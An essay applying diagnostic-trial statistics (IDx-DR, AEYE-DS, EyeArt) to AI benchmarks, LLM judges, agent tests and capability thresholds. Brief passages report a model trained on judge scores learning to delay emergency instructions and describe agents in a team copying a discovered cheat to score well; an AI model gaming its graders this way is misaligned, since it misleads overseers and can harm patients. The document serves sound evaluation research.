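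Physics benchmarks have similar faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to find the source of 308 errors across six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the grading program gave the model zero points for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the answer in the key, (√6/18)P.

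To avoid such mismatches, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) required numerical answers to its 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Each problem gave values for its quantities, so a program could compare the results without an AI model to interpret the algebra. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50. At first it appeared to have failed several more, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected ones.

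### Rechecking only the failures

Most audits of this kind begin with the answers that a benchmark marked wrong. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) covers the failed tasks of one agent on a data-engineering benchmark, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs, all scored as failures. Rechecking only failures is a sensible way to find faults in a benchmark, but it is a bad way to calculate a corrected score because it can raise the score but not lower it.

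In discrepant resolution, diagnostic researchers compare a new test with an imperfect one, apply a better reference standard only to the cases where the two disagree, and assume that both were right wherever they agreed. The FDA tells test makers not to calculate accuracy from results revised this way. It recommends also applying the reference standard to a random sample of the cases where the tests agree.

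Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and an agent passes 800. Auditors recheck all 200 failures and find that 150 were correct, which raises the score from 80% to 95%. They then check a random sample of 100 passes and find 10 wrong. That suggests about 80 of the 800 passes are wrong, so the best estimate of the score is 87%.

The physics results hold up fairly well against this objection. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt had failed. But on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, they reviewed every question, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

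Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking apparent failures but do not describe a similar review of answers that agreed with the key. For their problems, there is little danger that a wrong answer matched a wrong key. Two people can easily agree by chance on whether a patient is ill, but an agent and a physicist working separately will hardly ever arrive at the same wrong decimal number. The most likely exception is a shared source of error, which could include the AI tools that some of the physicists used when working out their solutions.

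### Human graders and AI judges

Much of what agents produce, such as summaries of medical visits or emails to customers, has no single correct form. Developers can ask experts to grade such work, but experts disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI program flagged possible problems. Three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The program's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist served as the standard.

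Experts are also slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. These judges rarely detect what is missing, which is a basic weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this with the kind of notes that AI "scribes" write after listening to a consultation. The lead author works for a company that sells AI evaluation.

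Fox and colleagues first looked for a trustworthy answer key. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, which researchers often treat as the truth. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. So they built their own key from the transcripts and made 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy of it with a single planted error.

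Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Random guessing would score 50%. Different wording, voting among several judges and automated tuning of the instructions did not solve the problem. Having the judge list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. In a separate study with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes, so the weakness seems specific to automated judges.

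An AI judge is itself a kind of diagnostic test, and developers can measure it like one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines a judge's sensitivity as the share of correct answers it accepts and its specificity as the share of wrong answers it rejects. A formula from 1978 then corrects the raw score:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

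If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, an agent that gets everything wrong will still score 30%, and an observed score of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 50%. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, so it fails when the judge is close to guessing, as with omissions, and that difference approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a comparison of two models can also be badly biased if the judge is more lenient towards one of them and the researchers assume the same error rates for both.

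A high rate of agreement with experts can hide an AI judge's failure to catch unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. If the judge misses all five and raises five false alarms, it agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes but has a sensitivity of zero. They want developers to publish the full two-by-two table, fix the judge's model and instructions before testing it, and have clinicians review a random sample of the notes it passed. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

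They also describe a subtler problem that arises when a developer acts on the scores. Suppose a scribe leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge fails to detect the omission. If the developer tries many versions of the scribe's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, that process won't correct the omission and may make it more common. Because the judge's scores have shaped the scribe, they are no longer an independent measure of it. In one study, a model trained on a judge's scores for medical consultations learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice.

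Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want every change made in response to a judge's scores to be tested separately, on sealed cases not used in development, by assessors who do not know which version they are grading. They present these requirements as proposals that still need testing, but their central point is hard to dispute, because a developer who selects for a high score can no longer treat that score as independent evidence.

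### Systems that outperform their graders

In the handheld-camera trial, the software found more of the disease than experts who read the same pictures. This somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because it raised many false alarms and the experts raised almost none. The trial could make the comparison because its reference standard was based on stereo photographs and scans, which provided better information than the handheld pictures. The people who read those images therefore did not have to be more skilled than the software.

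Test designers can give themselves a similar advantage by starting from the answer. Fox and colleagues knew which fact was missing from each note because they had removed it. Of their 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 produced a note that passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed in *TheoPhysEval* also started from its answer. The agent received a curve and had to find an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution plays on the wording of the question, so knowing the answer in advance does not guarantee a fair question.

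Later events can also serve as a standard. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, an untreated patient with a "disease present" result has about an 18.5% risk of developing proliferative or worse disease within three years, compared with less than 1.8% after a negative result. Such outcomes do not depend on anyone's skill at reading images. For an agent, the equivalent might be whether the software it wrote still works after six months, or whether a supplier disputes a payment. Developers who release a new model every few months will rarely wait that long.

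When experts correct an answer key because a system's answer differed from it, they should rework the problem without seeing the system's answer. Otherwise, that answer influences the key used to score the system.

### When the harm is an action

An eye trial has to find out the condition of each patient's eyes, and a severity scale then determines how to classify it. Testers of an agent often know what it did but still have to decide whether that was acceptable. For example, a complete log may show that the agent deleted a supplier's records without showing whether it was allowed to.

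To find such harm, the tester could compare the whole system before and after the run, looking for changes the task did not require. This would catch the deleted records, but not an agent that read a confidential file and changed nothing. The tester would need a record of each step to catch that. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers assessed safety and process reliability less consistently than task performance.

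Some actions break a clear rule, such as a payment above the agent's limit, and a program can count them. Others need judgement, such as whether an agent should have asked before cancelling an order. For these, developers could follow the reading centre's method by publishing a severity scale in advance, giving several reviewers the full log without telling them which system produced it, and accepting the majority's decision. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement between reviewers. If the question has a definite answer, such as whether a note kept an emergency instruction, someone should resolve the disagreement. If reasonable experts can differ, developers should report the range of opinion, because a single verdict would make the standard look firmer than it is.

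## Fixing endpoints and thresholds before the results

After testers agree on what counts as an error, and before they see any results, they should decide how many errors are too many. Otherwise, a company that has spent years on a product can find reasons, often in good faith, to call almost any score a success. Preregistration means recording the endpoints, thresholds and analysis in advance, so that outsiders can compare what the company planned with what it reported.

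### The hypothesis test in the IDx-DR trial

A hypothesis test starts from the assumption that the product is not good enough, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The product passes if its results would be very unlikely under that assumption. For IDx-DR, Abràmoff and colleagues set null hypotheses of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, and alternative hypotheses of 85% and 82.5%. The alternative hypothesis is the performance that planners assume when they calculate how many patients they need.

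The trial allowed a 2.5% risk of a false success on each measure. For a simple proportion, the test is:

z = (observed share − null share) ÷ √[null share × (1 − null share) ÷ number of people]

The denominator of z is the standard error, the typical amount of chance variation in a sample of this size. If the null hypothesis is true, z will exceed 1.96 only about 2.5% of the time.

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease, or 87.4%. Under the null hypothesis of 75%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so the result is about four standard errors above the null. The table gives the same calculation for specificity (556 of 621) and repeats both tests against the higher figures. The lower bounds are those Abràmoff and colleagues report for the raw counts, and their statistically adjusted figures lead to the same conclusions.

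| | Result | Lower 97.5% bound | z against the null | z against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 81.1% | 4.0 (null 75%) | 0.9 (alternative 85%) |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 86.5% | 7.2 (null 77.5%) | 4.6 (alternative 82.5%) |

The trial counted as a success only if it rejected both null hypotheses. If IDx could have claimed success on either measure alone, a poor product would have had two chances to pass, and the risk of a false success would have been nearly 5%. The trial also had no interim analyses. If a company tests its results halfway through and again at the end, and claims success if z exceeds 1.96 either time, its risk of a false success rises from 2.5% to about 4%.

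The number of patients follows from the two hypotheses and the power, which is the chance that the trial will succeed if the product really performs as well as the alternative:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + k × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the null, p₁ is the alternative, and k is 1.04 for 85% power or 1.28 for 90%. The formula gives 149 people with the disease for sensitivity at 85% power, and 682 people without it for specificity at 90% power. Abràmoff and colleagues planned for exactly these numbers. The specificity sample is much larger because its null and alternative are only 5 percentage points apart instead of 10, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. The trial ended with more people with the disease than planned (198) and fewer without it (621).

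### Whether IDx-DR beat 85%

The trial paper's abstract says that IDx-DR "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", which it gives as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, calls the same figures "performance thresholds". The trial did not show that sensitivity was above 85%, although this wording suggests it did. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least as well as IDx-DR in about one trial in five. To show a sensitivity above 85% by the trial's own standard of proof, IDx-DR would have needed to flag about 179 of the 198 patients, six more than it did.

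The paper also states its success rule as a probability of more than 97.5% that the alternative hypothesis is true, given the data. If every sensitivity was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true sensitivity was above 85% is about 80%, and the probability that it was above 75% is over 99.9%.

Two details confirm that the trial was designed to beat 75%. The sample size only makes sense if 85% was the assumed performance. In the worst-case analysis of the missing reference gradings, the interval for sensitivity runs from 76.7% to 84.2%, entirely above 75% and below 85%, and Abràmoff and colleagues conclude that it would still rule out the "inferiority hypotheses".

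The 85% figure may have been a separate condition, agreed with the FDA, that the observed sensitivity had to meet. If so, IDx-DR met it, but this is a much weaker requirement, since a system with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about half the time.

Proving a sensitivity above 85% would have required many people with the disease. For 85% power, the trial would have needed about 409 if the true sensitivity were 90%, and roughly 1,900 if it were 87.4%. The trial passed its actual test easily, and for specificity it also beat the higher figure. But the word "superiority" is wrong because it implies that the trial demonstrated a sensitivity above 85%, when it only observed one.

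### What the public registry recorded

IDx submitted its entry for the IDx-DR trial to ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government trial registry, on 10 November 2016, and the first participant enrolled in January 2017 (Syfrah, 2016, a copy of the entry). The entry lists five primary outcomes: sensitivity and specificity, each with and without correction, and imageability. It gives no numerical threshold for any of them, and the paper names only sensitivity and specificity as primary.

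Registration still helped, because IDx could not have hidden the trial's existence if it disliked the result. But the registry entry doesn't explain what 85% meant. Readers have to find that in the paper's methods section, or in the protocol and statistical analysis plan published with it. The paper also reports that the analysis began only after the plan was final and the data were locked, and that the statisticians had not seen the software's outputs until then. Under those conditions, even a late change to the plan could not have been a response to the results.

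A later change to the protocol is harder to accept as preregistration. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, another copy of the entry, reports that in September 2023 the company received an ethics exemption for a "retrospective confirmatory analysis" of how well the software detects macular oedema. More than six years after the last patient enrolled, the company amended the protocol to add this analysis, which the entry also calls "prospective". The reference standard for oedema did date from the first version of the protocol. But the 2018 paper had already reported the software's results for central swelling on the scans, and that it flagged 28 of the 29 patients whose photographs showed significant oedema. The company therefore already knew much of the answer when it chose the question. The analysis may be sound, but it cannot confirm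 a prediction the way the original test did.

### The threshold that AEYE-DS missed

AEYE Health wrote a clearer rule for its own system. The trial's protocol, *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021), requires the lower 97.5% confidence bound to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, so an observed value above the goal is not enough on its own. The same goals apply to the primary endpoint, which used one photograph of each eye centred on the macula, and to a secondary endpoint, which added a second photograph centred on the optic disc.

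The FDA's file on the device, as Innolitics reproduces it, gives the results:

| Photographs per eye | Measure | Correct | Result | Lower bound | Goal | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Sensitivity | 53 of 57 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 82% | Yes |
| One | Specificity | 370 of 405 | 91.4% | 88.2% | 87% | Yes |
| Two | Sensitivity | 54 of 57 | 94.7% | 85.6% | 82% | Yes |
| Two | Specificity | 359 of 405 | 88.6% | 85.2% | 87% | No |

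In the last row, as in the IDx-DR result for 85%, the observed value is above the threshold and the lower bound is below it. This was a failure under AEYE Health's rule, and the company reports it as one in its summary.

The company then argued that the failure did not matter. With the second photograph, the device found one more patient with the disease and raised 11 more false alarms. The summary calls this price "not too high" and claims that it "does not involve any risks", because the device would not miss patients with the disease. The FDA cleared the device with instructions that allow either version. Accepting a few more referrals to find more disease is a reasonable trade. But the two-photograph version still missed 3 of the 57 patients, and the FDA lists false positives among the risks of this type of device. A company could use the same argument to excuse almost any shortfall in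 specificity. AEYE Health had fixed the goal beforehand, so readers can at least see that it made the argument after the result.

The trial also met its primary endpoint only narrowly. If the software had missed one more patient, the lower bound for sensitivity would have been 81.1% and the trial would have failed. One patient could make this difference because only 57 people with the disease were fully analysable, although the protocol called for at least 66.

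The timing of the plan is less clear than its content. The public protocol, version 3.4, is dated 24 November 2021. *Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS Software Device*, trials.co's copy of the registry entry, says the trial started on 16 October 2020 and collected its last primary data on 28 November 2021. The registry entry appeared 12 days after the start. A protocol dated this late cannot show by itself what the company intended at the beginning, although earlier versions may have set the same goals. The protocol also planned an interim analysis that could raise enrolment to as many as 774 people, but the decision rules are withheld from the public copy. Such an analysis can be legitimate, but outsiders need the rules to check that it did not make success easier.

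In its trial of EyeArt, Eyenuk also had to choose which participants to count. The company designed the trial before any autonomous retinal system was on the market, but by the time it applied to the FDA, it could cite IDx-DR as a predicate. Innolitics reports that 915 people met the original criteria, but the analysis for the FDA covered 655. It left out 122 people enrolled at retina clinics, 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, 24 who were under 22 and 18 who had not completed the procedures. The summary describes the extra criteria as prespecified, and they brought the group closer to the device's intended users. Still, when a company removes 28% of its eligible participants, readers should see the results for both groups.

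### Two eyes of one patient

All these calculations assume that the results are independent. IDx-DR and AEYE-DS give one result per patient, based on the worse eye, so the assumption is reasonable. EyeArt gives a separate result for each eye, so the FDA's rule on several samples from one patient applies.

Statisticians estimate the effect of such clusters with a simple formula:

effective sample size = number of observations ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

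Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster, which ranges from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical results). Suppose a trial tests both eyes of 200 patients and ρ is 0.5. The 400 eyes then carry about as much information as 267 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 22% wider than the usual formula gives.

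A clustered bootstrap accounts for the correlation between a patient's two eyes without an estimate of ρ. A computer draws patients at random from the trial, putting each one back after the draw, until it has as many as the trial did. It includes both eyes each time it draws a patient. It then calculates the sensitivity in this new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. An ordinary bootstrap would draw eyes individually, which would break up the pairs and make the interval too narrow.

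Tests of agents have the same problem on a larger scale, because testers often run an agent many times on each task. If testers run an agent 20 times on each of 50 tasks, it may nearly always succeed on some tasks and nearly always fail on others, so runs of the same task are correlated. If that correlation, ρ, is 0.5, the 1,000 runs give only as much information as about 95 independent runs, and the correct confidence interval is more than three times as wide as one that treats all 1,000 as independent. More runs per task give a better estimate of the agent's reliability on these 50 tasks, but testers need more tasks to learn how it would do on others.

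### Agents that affect one another

Runs can also affect each other directly. If a developer tests a team of 100 agents that share messages and files, and one of them finds a way to get a good score by cheating, the others can read about the trick and may copy it.

In a connected team of agents, one early cheat could determine what dozens of others do, whereas one patient's retinopathy doesn't affect another's. If that happens, a tester who counts a team's 100 agents as 100 separate observations will be far too confident in the measured rate of cheating. The team is the better unit of analysis, so the tester needs many teams and should resample whole teams in the bootstrap. A low rate of cheating among agents tested alone may also be a poor guide to the rate in a team. Runs that start fresh and have no access to one another avoid these problems, though their results are still clustered by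 task.

### What a developer can change after seeing a score

IDx could not easily rerun its trial with different patients, but an AI developer has many settings to choose from and can often repeat a test overnight with new ones.

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Harness | A written policy on when to ask for confirmation more than halved one model's rate of unwanted outcomes in OpenAI's simulated offices |
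| Prompt | The best of several equally good prompts will look better than it is |
| Number of attempts | An agent that succeeds on 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time |
| Task subset | Removing faulty tasks only when the model has failed them can raise the score but never lower it |
| Compute | A higher limit on time or processing lets the agent finish tasks that it would otherwise abandon |

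Each choice can be sensible. A customer who can check the results may not mind five attempts, and developers should remove broken tasks. The problem arises when developers choose after seeing which option gives the best score, then report only that score.

Choosing the prompt with the best test score tends to overstate an agent's success rate. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on 200 tasks each, and the agent's true success rate is 60% with every one. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the ten results are independent, the best score will average about 65%, but the same prompt will average 60% on new tasks. If each prompt has a 2.5% risk of falsely passing the test, and the developer needs only one to pass, the overall risk of a false success rises to 22%.

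In tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer can have the opposite incentive, because a weak harness or a low compute limit makes a model look safer. A developer that wants to show a model cannot carry out a cyberattack therefore has to fix a minimum testing effort, as well as a maximum score, before the test. It could specify the tools, number of attempts and compute that a determined attacker might have.

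Developers who preregister a test can still try hundreds of prompts on practice tasks, choose one, and then run the preregistered test on tasks they have not used. They can also correct mistakes. OpenAI was right to revise GPT-6 Astra's health results when it found that it had misconfigured the test. In a preregistered test, the developer would publish the original result, the corrected one and the reason for the change.

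### A preregistration for one agent test

The invoice agent with the $500 payment limit can serve as an example. Its task resembles retinal screening, because it has to hold the faulty invoices for a person to review and pay the sound ones. A short preregistration might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One dated model version, with its harness and instructions; an outside organisation keeps a copy |
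| Cases | 301 faulty and 409 sound invoices that the developer has never used, each from a different supplier |
| Runs | One per invoice, in a fresh copy of the accounts, with a limit of ten minutes; a crash or timeout counts as an error |
| Right answers | Two accountants decide separately without seeing the agent's output, and a third settles disagreements |
| First endpoint | Share of faulty invoices held; the null hypothesis is 90%, so the agent must hold at least 282 of 301 |
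| Second endpoint | Share of sound invoices paid correctly; the null hypothesis is 95%, so the agent must pay at least 398 of 409 |
| Other harm | Any change to the accounts that the task did not require; a single case stops the release until the company has explained and fixed it |
| Interim analysis | None |
| Decision | If the agent misses either endpoint, a person must approve every payment |
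| Later changes | The company publishes the planned analysis beside any other |

The sample sizes come from the formula that reproduced the IDx-DR numbers. They give about 90% power for each endpoint if the agent really holds 95% of faulty invoices and pays 98% of sound ones. An agent that held every invoice, or paid every invoice, would pass one endpoint and fail the other. Using a different supplier for each invoice avoids most of the clustering.

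These thresholds are invented. A real company might base them on its clerks' error rate and the cost of a wrong payment. The plan would also reveal little about rare disasters, because even if the agent made no harmful change in 710 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.4%. But the test would require only a few hundred invoices and some accountants' time, far less than a trial with 900 patients does.

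### Capability thresholds as endpoints

An endpoint needs a measured quantity, a number and a decision rule. The thresholds that developers set for dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, have consequences when crossed, but they are mostly descriptions in words. In a retinal trial, such a description would correspond to the claim about the product. An endpoint for a dangerous capability would be a score on a particular test, together with a commitment about what the score would mean.

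Developers have some numerical thresholds, such as the 0.80 mark that Claude Mythos 5.1 passed on two of Anthropic's laboratory-planning tasks. If that mark had been an endpoint, readers could have worked out the decision from the scores. Anthropic instead applied its safeguards as a precaution.

That precaution is roughly what a formal test would have required. In the eye trials, the null hypothesis was that the product was inadequate, and the maker had to disprove it. The equivalent for a dangerous capability is to assume that the model has it. To release the model without extra safeguards, the developer would have to show that the upper confidence bound was below 0.80. Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored above 0.80 on both tasks, could not have passed such a test. This rule leads to more caution when the evidence is weak. If the model were instead assumed to lack the capability, a developer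 could avoid safeguards by running a small test.

The developer can also revise the rules by rewording the threshold, replacing the tests that count towards it, or changing what happens when a model crosses it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, allowed the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as it publicly acknowledged the change. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also lets a large developer change its framework, but requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer could therefore release a model under the new rules before explaining why it changed them.

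There are good reasons to allow revisions, since models saturate old tests and researchers discover risks that nobody had listed. A developer that kept to an outdated threshold could follow its own rules and still release something dangerous. The FDA also used judgement when it allowed the two-photograph version of AEYE-DS after a missed goal. But AEYE Health had to persuade a regulator that did not profit from the device, while an AI developer can revise its own threshold without anyone else's approval.

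As a workable compromise, a developer could keep the broad threshold in words and record a specific plan for each model before testing starts. The plan would list the tests, how much effort would go into them, the scores that would trigger safeguards and how the developer would combine conflicting results. The developer could tighten the plan at any time, but a loosened threshold would apply only to the next model, so that nobody could relax a limit because a finished model had just exceeded it.

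## Choosing the cases and correcting for enrichment

Even when a threshold is fixed in advance, the cases in the test affect how hard it is to reach. Medical companies choose their cases to some extent, often because rare conditions are expensive to study. The IDx-DR trial needed 149 people with more than mild retinopathy. If 10% of patients have the disease, a company must examine about 1,490 people to find 149, but if 30% have it, about 500 are enough. Enrichment means deliberately recruiting people, or choosing cases, that are more likely to show the condition. It makes a trial smaller and cheaper, but the participants then differ from the patients the product is for.

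### Recruiting patients with high blood sugar

Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the clinics began to look for patients with poorly controlled diabetes, meaning a high fasting blood glucose or an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months) above 9%. The protocol had provided for this step. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the trial's statistician decided when to start it, without seeing the software's results or the reading centre's grades. Someone who knew those results could have brought in easier patients when sensitivity looked weak.

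Of the 819 fully analysable participants, 319 came through enrichment. Subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for the ordinary recruits.

| | Ordinary recruits | Enriched recruits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 97 | 101 | 198 |
| Disease absent | 403 | 218 | 621 |
| Total | 500 | 319 | 819 |
| Prevalence | 19.4% | 31.7% | 24.2% |

Abràmoff and colleagues describe the whole group as representative of Americans with diabetes in age, sex and ethnicity, and present its prevalence as that of a representative sample. But nearly 40% of the group came through a search for people with high blood sugar, so the 19.4% prevalence among ordinary recruits is a better estimate for these clinics. At that rate, 819 ordinary recruits would have included about 159 people with the disease, so the trial would probably have reached its minimum of 149 without that search, though nobody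 could have known this halfway through.

### How the choice of cases changes accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity depend on which ill and which healthy people are in the trial, though not directly on prevalence. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reports that the accuracy of the cervical smear test in 1,781 women varied with age, setting and human papillomavirus test result. Spectrum bias is the distortion that results when the tested cases are milder, more severe or otherwise different from those met in use.

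IDx-DR's measured sensitivity depended on the share of severe cases in its trial. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people (97%) whose retinopathy or macular oedema threatened their sight, but only 136 of the other 160 people with the disease (85%). Its overall sensitivity of 87.4% is the average of these two rates, weighted by group size. If sight-threatening cases had made up 40% of the people with the disease instead of 19%, overall sensitivity would have been about 90%, and if they had made up 5%, it would have been just under 86%.

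Enrichment can lower specificity at the same time. Among people who do not have more than mild retinopathy, those with high blood sugar are more likely to have the mild form, and an eye with a few early lesions is easier to mistake for one that needs a referral than an eye with none.

The distortion is worst in a case-control design, where researchers recruit known patients and healthy volunteers separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls "the healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. It cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs overestimated performance threefold. If the threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, the usual measure in such reviews, a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% would appear to have about 87% for both.

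The effect does not always show up. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, then dropped the four that had recruited separate controls, and the results hardly changed. But the remaining five studies gave a sensitivity of 80% with an interval from 59% to 92%, which is too wide to rule out a substantial bias. The retinal trials selected people by risk factors such as blood sugar instead of by diagnosis, so they kept the borderline cases and avoided the worst of the problem.

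### Correcting the specificity of IDx-DR

IDx planned a correction for specificity before the trial. Its statisticians fitted a logistic regression, a model that relates the odds of an outcome to other facts about each person:

ln[s ÷ (1 − s)] = a + b × E

Here s is the chance that the software correctly clears a person without the disease, and E is 1 for an enriched recruit and 0 for an ordinary one. After estimating a and b from the data, the statisticians set E to 0 for everyone to estimate the specificity the trial would have found without enrichment. The estimate was 90.7%, compared with 89.5% in the raw counts.

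These figures are consistent with the software clearing 366 of the 403 ordinary recruits (90.8%) and 190 of the 218 enriched ones (87.2%). The Firth adjustment, a method for steadying estimates from small samples, accounts for the remaining tenth of a percentage point. In a model this simple, it adds half a person to each outcome, so 366 of 403 becomes 366.5 ÷ 404, or 90.7%. The real model may have been more complicated, because the published confidence interval is narrower than 403 people alone would give. If enrichment had no effect on specificity, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in six, so the trial provides only weak evidence that enrichment lowered it.

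The company planned no such correction for sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that enrichment was meant to recruit more people with severe disease. But recruiting more severe cases is how enrichment could inflate sensitivity, which is a reason to correct for it. The trial found no significant effect of HbA1c on sensitivity, but this is only mildly reassuring. With 97 ordinary and 101 enriched recruits who had the disease, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity between the groups only if the true gap was at least about 13 points.

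The FDA's summary, as Innolitics reproduces it, mistakenly calls the 87.2% figure "sensitivity corrected for enrichment". The model for sensitivity contained no term for enrichment, and the Firth adjustment alone accounts for the change from 87.4%, since (173 + 0.5) ÷ (198 + 1) is 87.2%.

### EyeArt's two cohorts

Eyenuk's trial of EyeArt allows a direct comparison. For the first several months, the clinics enrolled eligible patients in sequence. After that, they were allowed, but not required, to favor people with long-standing diabetes, insulin treatment or a high HbA1c. Innolitics' *EyeArt*, a copy of the FDA's summary for the device, reports the two periods separately, each split into primary care and ophthalmology clinics. The table below pools the two kinds of clinic and counts eyes in every row except the first.

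| | Sequential enrolment | Enrichment permitted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 235 | 420 |
| Prevalence | 51 of 470 (10.9%) | 137 of 840 (16.3%) |
| Sensitivity | 48 of 50 (96.0%) | 120 of 128 (93.8%) |
| Specificity | 350 of 399 (87.7%) | 572 of 669 (85.5%) |
| Positive predictive value | 48 of 97 (49.5%) | 120 of 217 (55.3%) |

If enrichment had brought in more severe cases, sensitivity should have been higher in the second, enriched cohort. It was about two points lower, but the first, sequential cohort had only 50 diseased eyes, so this difference is very weak evidence. Even if every eye were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity would run from about 5 points in favour of the enriched cohort to 9 points in favour of the sequential one. For specificity, it would run from about 2 points in favour of the enriched cohort to 6 points in favour of the sequential one.

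The cohorts also differ in ways unrelated to enrichment. About 80% of the sequential cohort came from ophthalmology clinics, while about 80% of the enriched cohort came from primary care. Among the primary care patients, 82% of the sequential group were Hispanic, compared with 13% of the enriched group. The sequential group also had a higher average HbA1c (9.2% against 7.8%), although the enriched group was supposed to be at higher risk. With these differences, comparing the cohorts can rule out a very large effect of enrichment but cannot isolate a small one.

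*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021), the published paper on the trial, covers 893 people instead of the FDA's 655. Correcting for enrichment raised the software's specificity from 85.0% to 87.8% and left sensitivity about the same. So in both trials, the raw specificity slightly understated how the software would do with ordinary patients.

### What a positive result means in an ordinary clinic

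Enrichment has a much larger effect on positive predictive value. The FDA's summary lists a value of 73% among the key results for IDx-DR, but that applies only to a group in which 24% of people have the disease. The table keeps sensitivity at 87.4% and specificity at 89.5% and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (the whole trial) | 73% | 96% |
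| 19.4% (ordinary recruits) | 67% | 97% |
| 10% | 48% | 98% |
| 5% | 30% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

At a prevalence of 5%, the software raises more than two false alarms for every real case it finds. A clinic that expected a positive predictive value of 73% might conclude that the software had broken. The negative predictive value rises because few patients have the disease. Even a test that cleared every patient would have a negative predictive value of 95% at this prevalence.

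EyeArt's cohorts allow a rough check of the method. Applying the enriched cohort's sensitivity and specificity to the sequential cohort's prevalence gives a predicted positive predictive value of about 45%. The observed value was 49%, a difference well within the range of chance.

When a condition is very rare, researchers may have to recruit cases and controls separately. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues describe doing this for a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Because the researchers in such a study decide how many participants have the condition, they cannot calculate predictive values from the results alone and need a prevalence figure from another source.

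### Red-team sets as enriched samples

Most safety tests of AI models resemble the hearing study. Serious failures are rare in ordinary use, so testers collect or invent situations likely to cause them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a set of difficult real conversations, built around cases that the company's existing models had handled poorly. It warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic" (ordinary users' requests). A failure rate from such a set should not be read as a forecast, just as clinics should not all expect 24% of their patients to have retinopathy.

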